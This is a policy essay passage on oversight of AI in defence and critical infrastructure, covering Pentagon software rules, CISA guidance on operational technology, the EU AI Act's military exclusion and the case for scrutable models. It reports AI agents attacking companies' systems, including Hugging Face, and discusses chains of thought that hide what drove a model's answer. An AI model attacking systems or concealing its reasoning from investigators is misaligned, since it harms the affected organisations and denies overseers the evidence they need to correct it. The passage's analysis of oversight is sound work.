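The Pentagon's most specific rules concern software. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for it, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. Other AI-generated code, including automated tests, goes through the same kind of review and security testing as code that people write. Checking the tests reduces the risk that a model's faulty tests will approve its faulty program.

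For each AI-enabled capability, the responsible part of the Pentagon must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them during use. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that officials present these rules as a way to adopt AI with confidence rather than to slow its adoption.

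Testing programs and recording which model version helped write them is a sensible way to deal with opacity. Reviewers can test a program without knowing why the model wrote it that way. If a fault appears later, the team can use the record to find other programs that the same model helped write.

GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* quotes a software lead at a Navy weapons centre as saying that teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. This suggests that reviewers examine the code rather than approve it automatically. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors get through, and teams may reject code for reasons unrelated to safety, such as style or poor fit with the rest of a program.

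Someone also has to decide which functions are critical. A change to how a program writes its logs may look harmless, but it could hide the 14 failed logins from the team that needs to see them. If nobody had classed logging as critical, the rules would not require a person to approve the change. The rules are also hard to extend beyond code. An intelligence estimate can be treated as unverified input too, but analysts have no test suite to run on it.

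### Industrial control systems

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises that AI such as language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, which includes the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories.

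They do not oppose all use of AI in such plants. Their principles are to understand the technology, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. For example, an operator might use a language model to summarise maintenance records but a simpler system to shut down a boiler when the pressure is too high. They also recommend designs that send data out of the control network for analysis without giving the AI a route back in.

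Standards for safety equipment help explain the agencies' caution. IEC 61508, an international standard, sets four levels of reliability for devices that must act in an emergency. The least strict requires a device to fail in fewer than one in 10 emergencies, and the strictest in fewer than one in 10,000. Establishing the strictest level by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent emergencies without a failure. Engineers can usually rely on more than tests, because they know how a valve or relay works and can calculate how often its parts will break. They can't yet do this for language models, which need far more testing because they are opaque.

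The guidance is not legally binding. Its weakness is that it can be unclear what counts as a "safety decision". For example, if a model tells an operator that an alarm is probably false, the operator still makes the decision but may have no time to check the model's reason.

### The exclusion from the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and human oversight for high-risk systems. Its article on oversight mentions automation bias. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

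The word "exclusively" limits the gap. If the police or a civilian rescue service later uses an army's system, that use falls under the Act. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must also follow the Act, although an army using the system does not have to. Developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe still have duties under the Act even if one of their customers is an intelligence agency.

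The exclusion is easier to defend as a division of legal powers than as a judgment about risk. Military use does not make a model less likely to misread a report. Armed forces must still obey the law of war, and member states can write their own rules, but neither requires them to publish error rates. The Act also leaves a gap in civilian cyber defence. It classifies AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A power company's alert classifier may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a missed intrusion could cut off the electricity.

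### Whether accountability needs scrutable models

Most of these rules hold a person responsible for what a model does. O'Keefe and Winter argue that this is not enough if nobody can find out why the model did it. They published their article on 18 November 2026, after a summer in which AI agents attacked several companies' systems. They conclude that AI must not become less scrutable as it becomes more capable, meaning that people must still be able to examine a system's reasons.

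The argument is that holding someone to account requires evidence of why something happened, because institutions treat accidents, carelessness and deliberate acts differently. When a model acts, much of that evidence is in its chain of thought. If new models are more capable because they reason without writing anything down, investigators lose that evidence just as the systems become able to do more harm.

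The first step is the most doubtful. The law can make a manufacturer pay for a faulty product without proving intent, and a government could hold agencies liable for every wrong strike in the same way. This would compensate victims and give agencies a reason to be careful. But an agency also needs to know what to repair. If a model dismissed an attack from Alice's account, the outcome looks the same whether the model lacked information, made a mistake in a long inference or had a planted bias, yet each problem needs a different remedy.

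The second step also needs care, because a chain of thought can omit what determined the answer. It is still evidence, and investigators can compare it with the model's actions. According to Henry, METR and its partner Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board when they examined the attack on Hugging Face. From logs of actions alone, they could have learned which systems the agents entered but much less about why.

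Secrecy in security work strengthens the case for AI that people can examine. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes how opaque AI makes classified decisions even harder to oversee. According to a Lawfare review of legal scholar Ashley Deeks's book on the subject, government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Outsiders can't make up for this because they may not know the system exists.

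One objection to demanding reliable explanations from models is that people also explain their decisions unreliably. In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. An officer may likewise be sincere but wrong when explaining a targeting decision. If armies accept such explanations from officers, it seems unfair to demand more from a model.

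This is a good reason not to require perfect faithfulness, but institutions don't rely on a person's explanation alone. A court or an inquiry can question the officer, look for a motive, read earlier messages and hear from colleagues, and an officer who lies can lose their career. These checks are hard to apply to a model, which has no career to lose and whose answers under questioning may have as little to do with the original decision as its first explanation did. A fault in a model can also affect every office that uses it on the same day, whereas one officer's hidden prejudice affects only that officer's cases.

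Investigators can run a model many times on the same case with one fact changed, which they cannot do with an officer. They can remove the analyst's remark or the name of the country and see whether the verdict changes, even if they distrust everything the model wrote. To do this, they need the same version of the model, the full input and the settings. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that the company's own researchers could not either. The Pentagon's software instruction requires a record of which model a team used, but investigators cannot run this test unless someone has also kept the model.
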